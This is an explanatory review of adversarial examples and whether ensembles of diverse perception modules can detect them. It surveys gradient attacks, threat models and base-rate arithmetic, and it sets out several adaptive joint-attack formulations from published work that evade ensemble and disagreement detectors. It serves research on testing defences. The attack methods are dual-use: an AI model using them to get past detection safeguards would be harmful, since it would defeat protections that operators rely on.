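# Can adversarial inputs be detected by ensembles of diverse perception modules?

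## Adversarial inputs, attackers and detectors

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model produce the wrong output. In the textbook case, small changes to a photograph's colour values, often too small for a person to notice, lead an image classifier to report the wrong object with high confidence. The problem predates modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early cases to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups with finding in 2013 that an attacker can compute such inputs for neural networks by following gradients. Researchers have since built adversarial speech, video, text and malware. *Position*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), points out that even the narrow version of the problem, small changes to pixels, remains largely unsolved.

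One proposed defence is a disagreement detector, which runs several different perception modules on the same scene and raises an alarm when their outputs differ by more than a threshold. A perception module is any component that turns raw input into a judgement or a representation, such as an object detector, a radar pipeline, or an encoder, which is a network that turns an image, sound or text into a vector for later components to use. Defenders hope that a change computed to fool one module will not affect the others, so the modules' outputs will differ. A detection rate for such a system means little unless we know which attacker it faced and what counted as a detection.

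### How an attacker finds the change

Training a classifier relies on a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the correct answer. Engineers compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjust the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input. For every colour value in the image, that gradient shows whether a slight increase would raise the loss or lower it, and the attacker nudges each value in the direction that raises it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail, takes many smaller steps:

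xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y the correct label, L the loss and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each colour value, so each value moves up or down by α. The projection Π takes any value that is further from the original than the rules of the test permit and moves it back to the edge of the permitted range. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because increasing a function is the same as decreasing its negative. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around single test images, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other method using gradients alone would do much better.

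Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes can have such large effects. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The total change grows with the number of values even though each shift stays tiny, and a 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 values. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. In their 2014 experiments, a digit classifier trained on images with random noise still misclassified at least 86% of images altered using the model's gradient.

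The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Other budgets limit the number of pixels that change, or the overall length of the change as a vector. All of them are meant to keep the correct answer the same, since, as Rando and colleagues remark, swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack.

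Real attackers don't have to keep within such a limit. A malware author, for example, can change any number of bytes as long as the program still works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, acknowledge that tests with small pixel changes match real threats poorly, but defend them because a system that fails them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Passing such a test is therefore only weak evidence of security. For systems that take several kinds of input (modalities), such as images, sound or radar, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, set a separate limit on changes to each kind. A robustness claim about a system with a camera and a microphone must therefore specify two limits.

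### What the attacker knows

Attackers differ in their access to the models and, separately, in whether they take the defence into account.

A white-box attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients of every module. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, and a grey-box attacker falls in between, perhaps knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. Black-box attackers have two main methods. One is to send queries and watch how the outputs change. According to NIST, recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and some work even when the system returns only a label. The other is transfer, in which the attacker computes the input on a substitute model, because an input made to fool one model often fools another. Transfer has become effective against current systems. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computed images on three openly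 available encoders, without querying its targets, and misled ten commercial frontier models 77.1% of the time on average.

A static attacker ignores the defence. The usual static test runs projected gradient descent against one classifier, then checks whether the detector flags the result. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and adds a term to the loss that grows as the input gets closer to triggering it. The search then looks for an input that the model gets wrong and the detector accepts. Against a disagreement detector, the attacker needs a joint attack, which optimises one input against several modules together. The attack usually also has to be consistent, meaning that the modules' wrong outputs agree.

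The two distinctions are independent. An attacker can know every weight of the classifier and still be static towards the detector. An attacker can also be adaptive with little access. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes an attacker who knows the type of detector and how it was trained but doesn't have the trained detector, and so builds a substitute and hopes that attacks on it will transfer. The labels are not used consistently. NIST's definition of a white-box attack includes adaptive attacks, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) noted that earlier papers had used "white-box" for different threat models. Readers of a paper that reports "white-box" results should therefore check whether the attack had the detector's gradients or only the classifier's.

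Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the defence. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and require that the defender can easily replace any secret that leaks, and that an attacker cannot work the secret out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, as long as the attacker is allowed to know their distribution. A secret choice of encoders probably does not, since replacing a leaked set means finding or training new ones.

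Security is also hard to measure. A system is secure only if no attack works, and a failed attack may just show that the attack was poor. In the classic example, gradient masking, the defence makes gradients useless to the attack and scores well, but the fooling inputs still exist and an attacker can find them by searching another way. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat success against an attacker unaware of the defence as a "bare-minimum" that suggests nothing about further attacks. Their view is supported by Carlini and Wagner, who broke all ten of the detectors they examined. Capping the attacker's computing time does not help either. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives the example of two defences, one that an attacker breaks in one second and another that takes ten. The second is no more robust than the first.

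Full knowledge is a standard for testing, but many actual attackers know much less. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, and of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access and 16 white-box. Carlini and colleagues consider it legitimate for a defender to openly claim protection against weaker attackers only, and hold that an attack outside the stated conditions does not refute such a claim.

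### Correct answers and refusals

A system can defend against adversarial inputs by classifying them correctly, or by detecting them and refusing to answer. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines success for both. A classifier succeeds on an image if it correctly labels the original and every altered version within the budget. A detector succeeds if it correctly labels the original and, for each altered version within the budget, either labels it correctly or refuses to answer. Refusing the original counts as an error, because otherwise a system that refused every input would score perfectly.

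Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial inputs and classifying them correctly are closer in difficulty than they appear. Detection seems easier because the system doesn't have to work out what the image really shows. Under these definitions, an attacker beats a disagreement detector only if the input produces a wrong final answer and keeps the modules' disagreement within the threshold, so an attacker who fools one module out of five but sets off the alarm has failed.

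That scoring suits a content filter that can send doubtful images to a person, but it suits a moving car less well because the car still has to do something after the alarm. An attacker who only wants the car to stop can succeed by provoking refusals. Carlini and colleagues also note that in some settings a system may refuse adversarial inputs but must still handle ordinary noisy ones. A disagreement detector risks refusing these noisy inputs whenever fog, glare or a dirty lens affects its modules unequally.

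The usual summary figure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs the system still handles correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Nobody can check every permitted change to an image, so testers run a set of attacks and count an input as lost if any of them succeeds. The public leaderboard RobustBench bases its ranking on AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that a high score from such a sequence may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, with no way to tell which. They also object to testing at a single budget, because robust accuracy falls faster for some models than for others as the budget ε grows. When they varied ε on one standard image set, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

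### False alarms and base rates

Detectors need a second set of measures, because a detector can catch every attack by flagging every input. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Most detectors give each input a suspicion score, and the defender picks a threshold that trades missed attacks against false alarms. AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

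Detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false positive rate, which is what a defender most needs to know. If one detector ranks 90% of attacked images above every clean image and the other 10% below every clean image, its AUC is 0.9 and it can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms. If another ranks 10% of clean images above every attacked image and the rest below, its AUC is also 0.9, but it catches no attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

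A 1% false positive rate can be far too high when attacks are rare. For example, a detector might catch 95% of attacks at that rate in a service where one input in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million inputs, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and raise false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs. Only about one alarm in 106 would be real. Catching every attack would improve that only to about one in 101, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would make nearly half the alarms real. When attacks are rare, the false positive rate therefore matters much more to whoever answers the alarms than catching the last few percent of attacks. A disagreement detector's modules must agree very closely on ordinary inputs before its alarms are very useful.

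NIST describes a similar commercial case, a phishing web page detector that combined several models examining different aspects of a page's image. The detector sent security analysts the inputs it marked as uncertain. Among 4,600 of these inputs, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using gradients.

### Three kinds of redundancy

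Proposals for catching attacks through disagreement differ mainly in where the second opinion comes from.

The first source is a set of encoders that process the same image but may differ in architecture, training data or training objective. Their vectors are rarely in the same space, so the detector usually compares the labels or similarity scores computed from them. The attacker must find a single change to the image, within one perturbation budget, that works on every encoder.

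A defender can also use a single model and run it on several randomly altered copies of the input, for example cropped, resized, blurred or with added noise, to see whether its answers are unstable. Even an attacker who knows the whole procedure doesn't know which random changes will be applied to a given input. The ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested included two early, similar methods. One blurred the image before classifying it, and the other switched off random parts of the network over repeated runs and flagged inputs whose outputs varied too much.

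When modules use different sensors or modalities, they no longer share an input. A camera, a radar and a laser scanner pick up different physical signals from the same object, and a video's soundtrack may not match its pictures. An attacker who controls only the image leaves the other channels intact. An attacker who can reach every channel can make limited changes to each, but must keep the false readings consistent. NIST reports conflicting findings on models that combine modalities. Some papers found a degree of resilience, while others found the models vulnerable to simultaneous attacks on all modalities.

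## The case that diverse modules expose an attack

An attacker who follows one model's gradients produces a change to the input that is fitted to that model's weights, and a model with other weights has other weak points. Proponents of disagreement detectors conclude that a different model will probably still give the right answer, and that the disagreement between the two will expose the attack.

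Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, made this case for speech recognition. In one example, they altered a recording of "I wish you wouldn't" so that DeepSpeech 0.1.0, an open-source recogniser, transcribed it as "a sight for sore eyes". Google's and Amazon's recognisers both returned the original sentence. DeepSpeech 0.1.1, a minor update with the same architecture, returned "I wish you live", which is wrong but nothing like the attacker's phrase. With those three recognisers as checks on DeepSpeech 0.1.0, the detector reached 99.88% accuracy on 2,400 clean and 2,400 attacked recordings. All the attacks were static, and at the time nobody had a systematic way to fool several recognisers at once. A checking module must also be accurate on clean speech. When Zeng and colleagues used Kaldi, which made many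 mistakes on such speech, the detector's accuracy fell below 80%.

*Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2022) explains the effect through decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where a classifier's answer changes. Two classifiers can agree on ordinary photographs even if their boundaries are in different places. Alam and colleagues trained a second classifier on images they had cut into blocks and shuffled. On a photograph of a dog, the gradient towards the wrong label "cat" looked very different for the two classifiers, so a step that moves one towards "cat" need not move the other.

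Alternative models are easy to find. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) study sets of models that are almost equally accurate but rely on different features. They argue that an attack built for one model may not transfer to the others, so an institution that discovers an attack can switch models without retraining. But they also found that each extra model an outsider can inspect reveals more about the training data.

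### The detector and its arithmetic

A disagreement detector with modules f₁ to fₖ can be written as

D(x) = max over all pairs i, j of d(fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x)); raise the alarm if D(x) > τ

d measures how far apart two outputs are, and τ is the threshold. The defender usually sets τ by running clean inputs and choosing a value that their disagreement rarely exceeds. The choice of d depends on the kind of output. Zeng and colleagues, for example, compared how similar the transcripts would sound. Some designs compare every checker with one main module, and others replace the maximum with an average. *AMDS* (2026) describes a detector for attacks on computer networks that runs six classifiers and averages the variance of their predictions.

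The appeal of adding modules comes from a short calculation. Suppose an attack has fooled the main module and k others check it. Each checker misses the attack with probability p, meaning that its output stays close enough to the wrong answer to raise no alarm. If the misses are independent,

P(all k miss) = pᵏ

Five checkers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss one in 100,000. Even ten checkers that each miss half would together miss only about one in 1,000.

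Adding checkers also raises the false alarm rate. If k independent checkers each wrongly flag a clean input with probability q, and any one of them can raise the alarm, the combined false positive rate is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For five checkers at 1% each, that is 4.9%. In the earlier example of a million inputs, 100 of them attacks, this would mean about 49,000 false alarms. To keep the combined rate at 1%, the defender would have to hold each checker to about 0.2%, and the stricter thresholds would let more attacks through.

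The defender can reduce this trade-off by requiring two alarms out of five. With the same figures, the false positive rate falls to about 0.1% and the detector misses roughly one attack in 2,200, both better than any single checker. Zeng and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to combine all the similarity scores. Its false positive rate was 0.04% with three checking recognisers, compared with 0.25% to 1.71% with one.

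All of this depends on p being small and the misses being independent, but p can vary widely with the attack. In *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, Steinberg and Munro (2021) trained 1,025 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, attacked one, and tested the other 1,024 on the altered images. A single gradient step fooled the attacked network on 79% of images and the others on 38%. Ten smaller steps fooled it on 99% and the others on 59%. A slower attack, tuned to transfer better, fooled the others on 94%. At that rate, five checkers would all be wrong about 73% of the time even if they failed independently, although they might still disagree by choosing different wrong labels.

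Steinberg and Munro's own detectors learned from the networks' internal representations instead of comparing the networks' answers. In many of their tests, detection accuracy rose as they added networks, usually by more than in a control where every detector used the same network. This is good evidence that extra models add information about static attacks, even when the models are near-copies of each other.

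### Making modules differ

The simplest way to get diversity is to choose modules of different kinds. The six classifiers in *AMDS* include decision trees, linear models and neural networks. *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (2020) describes a system that checks a target model against five others, chosen for their structural differences and how much they disagree in practice.

It isn't clear how much a difference in architecture alone helps expose an attack. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether other models could catch 49 harmful prompts that an attack had got past a text safety classifier. Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted, caught 37 of them (75.5%), and the best alternative caught 93.9%. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model, caught 83.7% and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts.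 Leong found no strong evidence that different architectures explained the detections, though a comparison of four models could easily have missed an effect.

Another approach is to train the modules to disagree. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five networks together with the loss

J = (average classification loss on x) + λ · (average of σₙ(x̃) · σₘ(x̃) over all pairs n, m)

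where x is a clean image, x̃ is the same image with random noise added, and σₙ is the list of probabilities that network n assigns to the labels. The product σₙ · σₘ is close to 1 when two networks confidently choose the same label and 0 when they have no label in common. The second term therefore penalises agreement on noisy images, even when the networks agree on the correct label. Bagnall and colleagues hoped that networks which had learned to split just outside the training data would also split on adversarial inputs.

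Each network ranks the labels, starting from 0 for the most likely, and the detector measures disagreement by adding up the ranks for each label. If all five networks put the same label first, that label's total is 0. The detector flags the input as a possible attack when the lowest total exceeds a threshold.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the ensemble detected 68.1% of images from a strong white-box attack that aimed only at misclassification, and wrongly flagged 4.6% of clean images. Two other results fit the theory badly. The detector flagged 39.2% of images with harmless random noise, which would be a serious problem for a real camera. It also caught only 6.4% of images from a static version of the same attack, which ignored the defence and should have been easier to detect. The ensemble labelled fewer than half of these attacked images correctly. Detection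 of a simpler attack fell from 48.8% to 27.1% when the attacker also tried to make the ensemble's members agree.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, avoid penalising agreement on the right answer. They take each network's probabilities, delete the entry for the correct label, and scale the remaining list to length 1. With these lists as the columns of a matrix M, they define ensemble diversity as

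ED = det(MᵀM)

This is the squared volume of the shape the columns span. For two networks it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The score is 0 when both networks spread probability over the wrong labels in the same proportions, and 1 when they assign it to entirely different wrong labels.

Their adaptive diversity promoting regulariser, which training tries to make large, is

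ADP = α · H(F) + β · log(ED)

where F is the networks' average prediction, H is its entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over the labels), and α and β set the strength of each part. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term has no effect on the ideal solution without the entropy term, because each network would then put all its probability on the correct label. With both terms, three networks and ten labels, the ideal solution gives each network its own three wrong labels. One network might have slight doubts between a dog and a frog, car or ship, while another's doubts concern a plane, truck or cat. An attacker who pushes the image towards "frog" would then make easy progress on one network and little on the others.

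The regulariser slightly increased the individual networks' errors on clean CIFAR-10 images but not the ensemble's, whose error rate was 6.56% with it and 6.78% without. Under a ten-step white-box attack with a budget of 0.01, it raised accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4%. Attacks also transferred less between members, and Pang and colleagues used the diversity measure to score how suspicious an input was. The test was fairly mild, since ten steps is a short search and the budget is about a third of 8/255.

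### Comparing an image with simplified copies

Feature squeezing produces the second opinion without a second model. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, run one classifier g on an image and on a simplified copy of it, then compute

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

which adds up the differences in probability across all labels. The score runs from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one label for the original and of another for the copy.

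Xu and colleagues reason that an image contains far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the attacker hides the change in the excess detail. One squeezer reduces the number of colour levels. On handwritten digits, it rounds every pixel to black or white, so a pixel that the attacker has raised from 0.1 to 0.4 becomes 0, just as it would have without the attack. Rounding does nothing against an attack that changes a few pixels completely, but median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, removes many of these isolated changes. Since the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, they apply several squeezers and keep the highest score. They acknowledge that this can raise false positives, because the highest score for a clean image comes from the squeezer that damages it most.

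With thresholds set to target about 5% false positives, the combined detector caught 98% of successful static attacks on handwritten digits and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs of ImageNet. Detection varied widely by attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every image from some attacks but only 21% from the single-step gradient attack. The same model processes every copy of an image, so there is less reason to expect independent failures than with separately trained models. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that an attacker who knew the squeezers could defeat them.

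### The precedent in software

Zeng and colleagues took their idea from N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. The method copies the successful use of redundancy in hardware. Spare components wear out more or less independently, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the same does not automatically hold for design mistakes. Some safety systems used two programs only to detect faults. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control system disconnected if its two programs differed by more than a threshold, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs disagreed.

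Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

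The shared mistakes came from hard parts of the problem. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. Some proponents disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The original conclusion was that several versions might still help, but less than the independence calculation predicts.

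A replication with AI-written programs supports both parts of that conclusion. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, collected 48 working programs for the same task from five agent systems in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting evidently removed mistakes that only one program made and left the shared ones. Many of the shared mistakes came from computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

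The comparison with disagreement detectors is imperfect. Both experiments counted an input as a joint failure even if the programs were wrong in different ways, and a detector would have flagged some of those cases. But the inputs were random, whereas an attacker looks for inputs on which the modules fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

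### What the view predicts

If different modules have different weaknesses, an input computed to fool one should rarely fool the others, and attacks should transfer least between modules that share neither training data nor architecture. The miss rate should also keep falling as the defender adds checkers. If one checker misses 20% of attacks, two should miss about 4% and three about 0.8%. If the miss rate levels off early, that would mean the modules share weaknesses, as the programs that computed the wrong circle did.

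The view also makes the stronger prediction that each added module should force a joint attacker to use a larger perturbation budget or accept more failures, because one change would have to work against several sets of gradients at once. Making the modules agree on the same wrong answer should be harder still. If an attacker can fool every module and make their wrong answers agree within the original budget, poor transfer only showed that earlier attacks had not targeted the other modules.

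Training for diversity should keep its advantage when the attacker includes the diversity measure in the loss, and it should not make the modules disagree on ordinary noisy inputs.

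## The case that an informed attacker fools every module at once

A disagreement detector is a function of the input, just like the modules it compares, so an informed attacker can optimize one change to the input against the detector and all the modules together. Critics conclude that poor transfer of attacks between modules gives little protection against such an attacker.

With modules f₁ to fₖ, a disagreement score D and an alarm threshold τ, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

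‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ Σᵢ ℓ(fᵢ(x′), t) + max(D(x′) − τ, 0) ]

The first term keeps x′ close to the original image x. Each ℓ is a loss that falls as module i's output moves towards t, the wrong label the attacker wants, and the last term is positive only while D exceeds the threshold. Attackers try a range of values for the constant c, because if c is too small, the search returns an almost unchanged image that fools no module, and if it is too large, the image is badly distorted. Against a disagreement detector, the last term may be almost unnecessary, because if every module confidently outputs t, the modules agree and D is already low.

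An image that fools every module at once may not exist within a given limit on the size of the changes. But each module adds only one condition, and the attacker can adjust 3,072 colour values even in a small CIFAR-10 photograph.

### Putting the detector into the search

Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose detecting adversarial inputs. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner then wrote an attack for each detector. Five detectors turned out to add no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

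Several of the detectors used a second network to recognise attacked images. To attack these, Carlini and Wagner treated "attacked" as one more label. Suppose the classifier gives N labels the scores Z(x)₁ to Z(x)ₙ, and the detector gives a score S(x) that is positive when it suspects an attack. They combined the two into a single classifier G, which keeps the N original scores and adds one more:

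G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (S(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

G outputs the extra label when S(x) is positive and the classifier's usual answer when S(x) is negative. An ordinary attack on G, aimed at any of the N original labels except the right one, therefore finds an image that the classifier misclassifies and the detector accepts. Against one detector for handwritten digits, this worked every time, and the average size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values between 0 and 1. Another detector, which took the classifier's inner layers as input, had caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. The attack on G beat it with changes that were 34% larger and still invisible.

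Some detectors relied on accidental features of the data. One worked on digits because their borders are almost always blank and common attacks left faint marks there, but it could not distinguish clean photographs from attacked ones. Another measured how typical the network's internal response to an image was, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images looked more typical than the originals.

### Detectors built from several parts

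In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), Warren He, James Wei and colleagues tested whether weak detectors are strong in combination, using attackers who fully knew the defence. They started with Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing, with one colour-rounded and one smoothed copy of each image. Rounding colours gives the attacker no useful gradient, so they followed the gradients for the original image and the smoothed copy, and kept only results whose full disagreement score, including the rounded copy, fell below the threshold. This succeeded on every digit they tried. The average change was 4.76, compared with 3.86 when the defence only rounded colours and 1.38 with no defence. On CIFAR-10 the average change was 0.60, and the attacked images had a lower average disagreement score (0.168) than the clean ones (0.225).

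The second defence was an ensemble of 21 digit classifiers. One generalist covered all ten digits, and 20 specialists each covered a subset, chosen based on which digits attacks tend to confuse. Its designers assumed that an attacker could not fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once. He et al. picked a random wrong digit for each image and summed the losses of all the classifiers that could output it. Every attack succeeded, with a unanimous vote for the wrong digit. The changes to the images were 81% larger than those needed against a single classifier.

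The third defence combined three unrelated detectors for the same CIFAR-10 classifier, any of which could flag an input as adversarial. The attack used the extra-label method, with S(x) set to the highest of the three detectors' scores. The average change rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still less than one step in 255 for a typical colour value.

He and colleagues attribute this weakness to adversarial images transferring between detectors. Images made to evade either of the two neural-network detectors also evaded the third, a statistical one, more than 90% of the time. Images made to evade the statistical detector evaded the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. The joint attack still evaded all three, so poor transfer between two detectors doesn't mean that an attack on both will fail.

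Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, the one that switches off random parts of a network was the most like a disagreement detector and the hardest to beat. It caught 95% of static attacks on CIFAR-10. The extra-label attack failed against it because the detector still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner then removed the detector from the attack's objective. They fixed a set of randomly thinned networks and altered each image to push all of them towards the same wrong label, which fooled the defence 98% of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 images were about five times larger than without the defence but still invisible, and those to digits were close to noticeable. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

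Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke a similar check for speech recognition. The detector transcribes a whole recording and, separately, its opening part, and flags the recording if the second transcript doesn't match the beginning of the first. They attacked the full recording together with its first quarter, half and three quarters. They got the phrase they wanted past the detector every time, and the median size of the largest change to the sound wave rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

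### Ensembles under stronger attacks

The speech detector was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues chose from recent papers at three leading machine-learning conferences to illustrate different ideas. They reported on every defence they chose. All thirteen did substantially worse than their papers had reported. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

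Three of the thirteen defenses were ensembles. They combine their members' outputs to classify images rather than to detect attacks, but they still test whether one change can fool several deliberately different networks. Pang and colleagues had trained the members of the first ensemble to differ in which wrong labels they gave probability to. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released networks, keeping the original perturbation limit of 0.01. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps instead of 10 cut it to 10%, and three random restarts cut it to 7%. They then used an attack that starts from a heavily distorted image the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times cut accuracy to 0%.

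EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and attacked the average. In the third ensemble, each network learns a different two-way split of the labels, and their outputs together form a code for the answer, with some redundancy to tolerate errors.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-tested a newer design. This defense makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of one network, and combines them with a rule meant to stop any single layer from dominating.

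| Ensemble | Image set | Accuracy in earlier test | Accuracy under new attack | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 48.4% | 0% | 0.01 |
| EMPIR | CIFAR-10 | 13.5% | 1.5% | 0.1 earlier, 0.031 new |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | 57% | under 5% | 0.031 |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% | 8/255 |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% | 8/255 |

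EMPIR's two figures are not directly comparable, because the new attack did more damage with less than a third of the budget.

The pattern extends beyond photographs. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, tested 12 detectors of malware, network intrusion and spam, and found that combining models did not guarantee more robustness against adaptive attackers. Similar attacks have been tested on detectors of AI-generated images, which aren't designed to detect attacks. *RAID* (2025) describes an attack that combines the gradients of several such detectors to compute a single perturbation. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests three detectors, using both single image-reconstruction networks and ensembles of them. A perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255 was generally enough to reduce the AUC to 0.5 or lower.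 The attack wasn't tailored to any one detector, and all three received the same images.

### Why the defenders' own tests looked better

The simplest fault was testing only against static attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The thirteen defences were still broken because many of the adaptive attacks in those papers were poor.

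Some of Pang and colleagues' attacks stopped too early. These used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a colour value could reach the edge of the permitted range only by moving in the same direction nearly every time. They tried many attacks, but three of the main ones were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too. One warning sign was that, at a budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, against 27.8% for a model hardened by adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Later ensemble designers accepted the criticism. *TRS* (2021) notes that the ensemble is vulnerable to attacks that run until they converge. *DVERGE* (2020) reports that attacks transferred from other models sometimes did more damage to it than white-box attacks, which suggests gradient masking.

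Other attacks optimised the wrong objective. The error-correcting ensemble's code took logarithms in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable. Its paper reported nearly 40% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square. No classifier can tell ten kinds of object apart when every image is the same grey square, so the attack must have been failing. The designers had taken the same results as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable steps and used a different loss.

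Another of the thirteen defences had one detector for each label and consulted only the detector for the label the classifier had chosen. The designers' attack could use up its allowed perturbation raising the score of a detector that was not consulted. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong label at a time, and robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% at a false positive rate of 5%. A second version of this defence held up better, with robust accuracy falling from 55% to 37%, but that is still below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

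An attack that takes the defence into account should do clearly better than one that ignores it. When it doesn't, Tramèr and colleagues take that as a sign that the attack is badly designed. Bagnall and colleagues' ensemble caught far more white-box attacks than static ones. By this standard, that odd result is better evidence of a badly designed white-box attack than of a good detector.

Researchers can also check an attack directly. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues rebuilt the last layer of the multi-resolution ensemble so that a fooling image always existed near the original, then ran the attack from the earlier evaluation. The attack found one only 60% of the time because the rule for combining layers was hiding the gradients. When they replaced the rule with a plain average, attacked that version and tried the resulting images on the original ensemble, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from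 54% to 33%. Accounting for the random noise, adding more steps and using a better loss lowered it to 11%.

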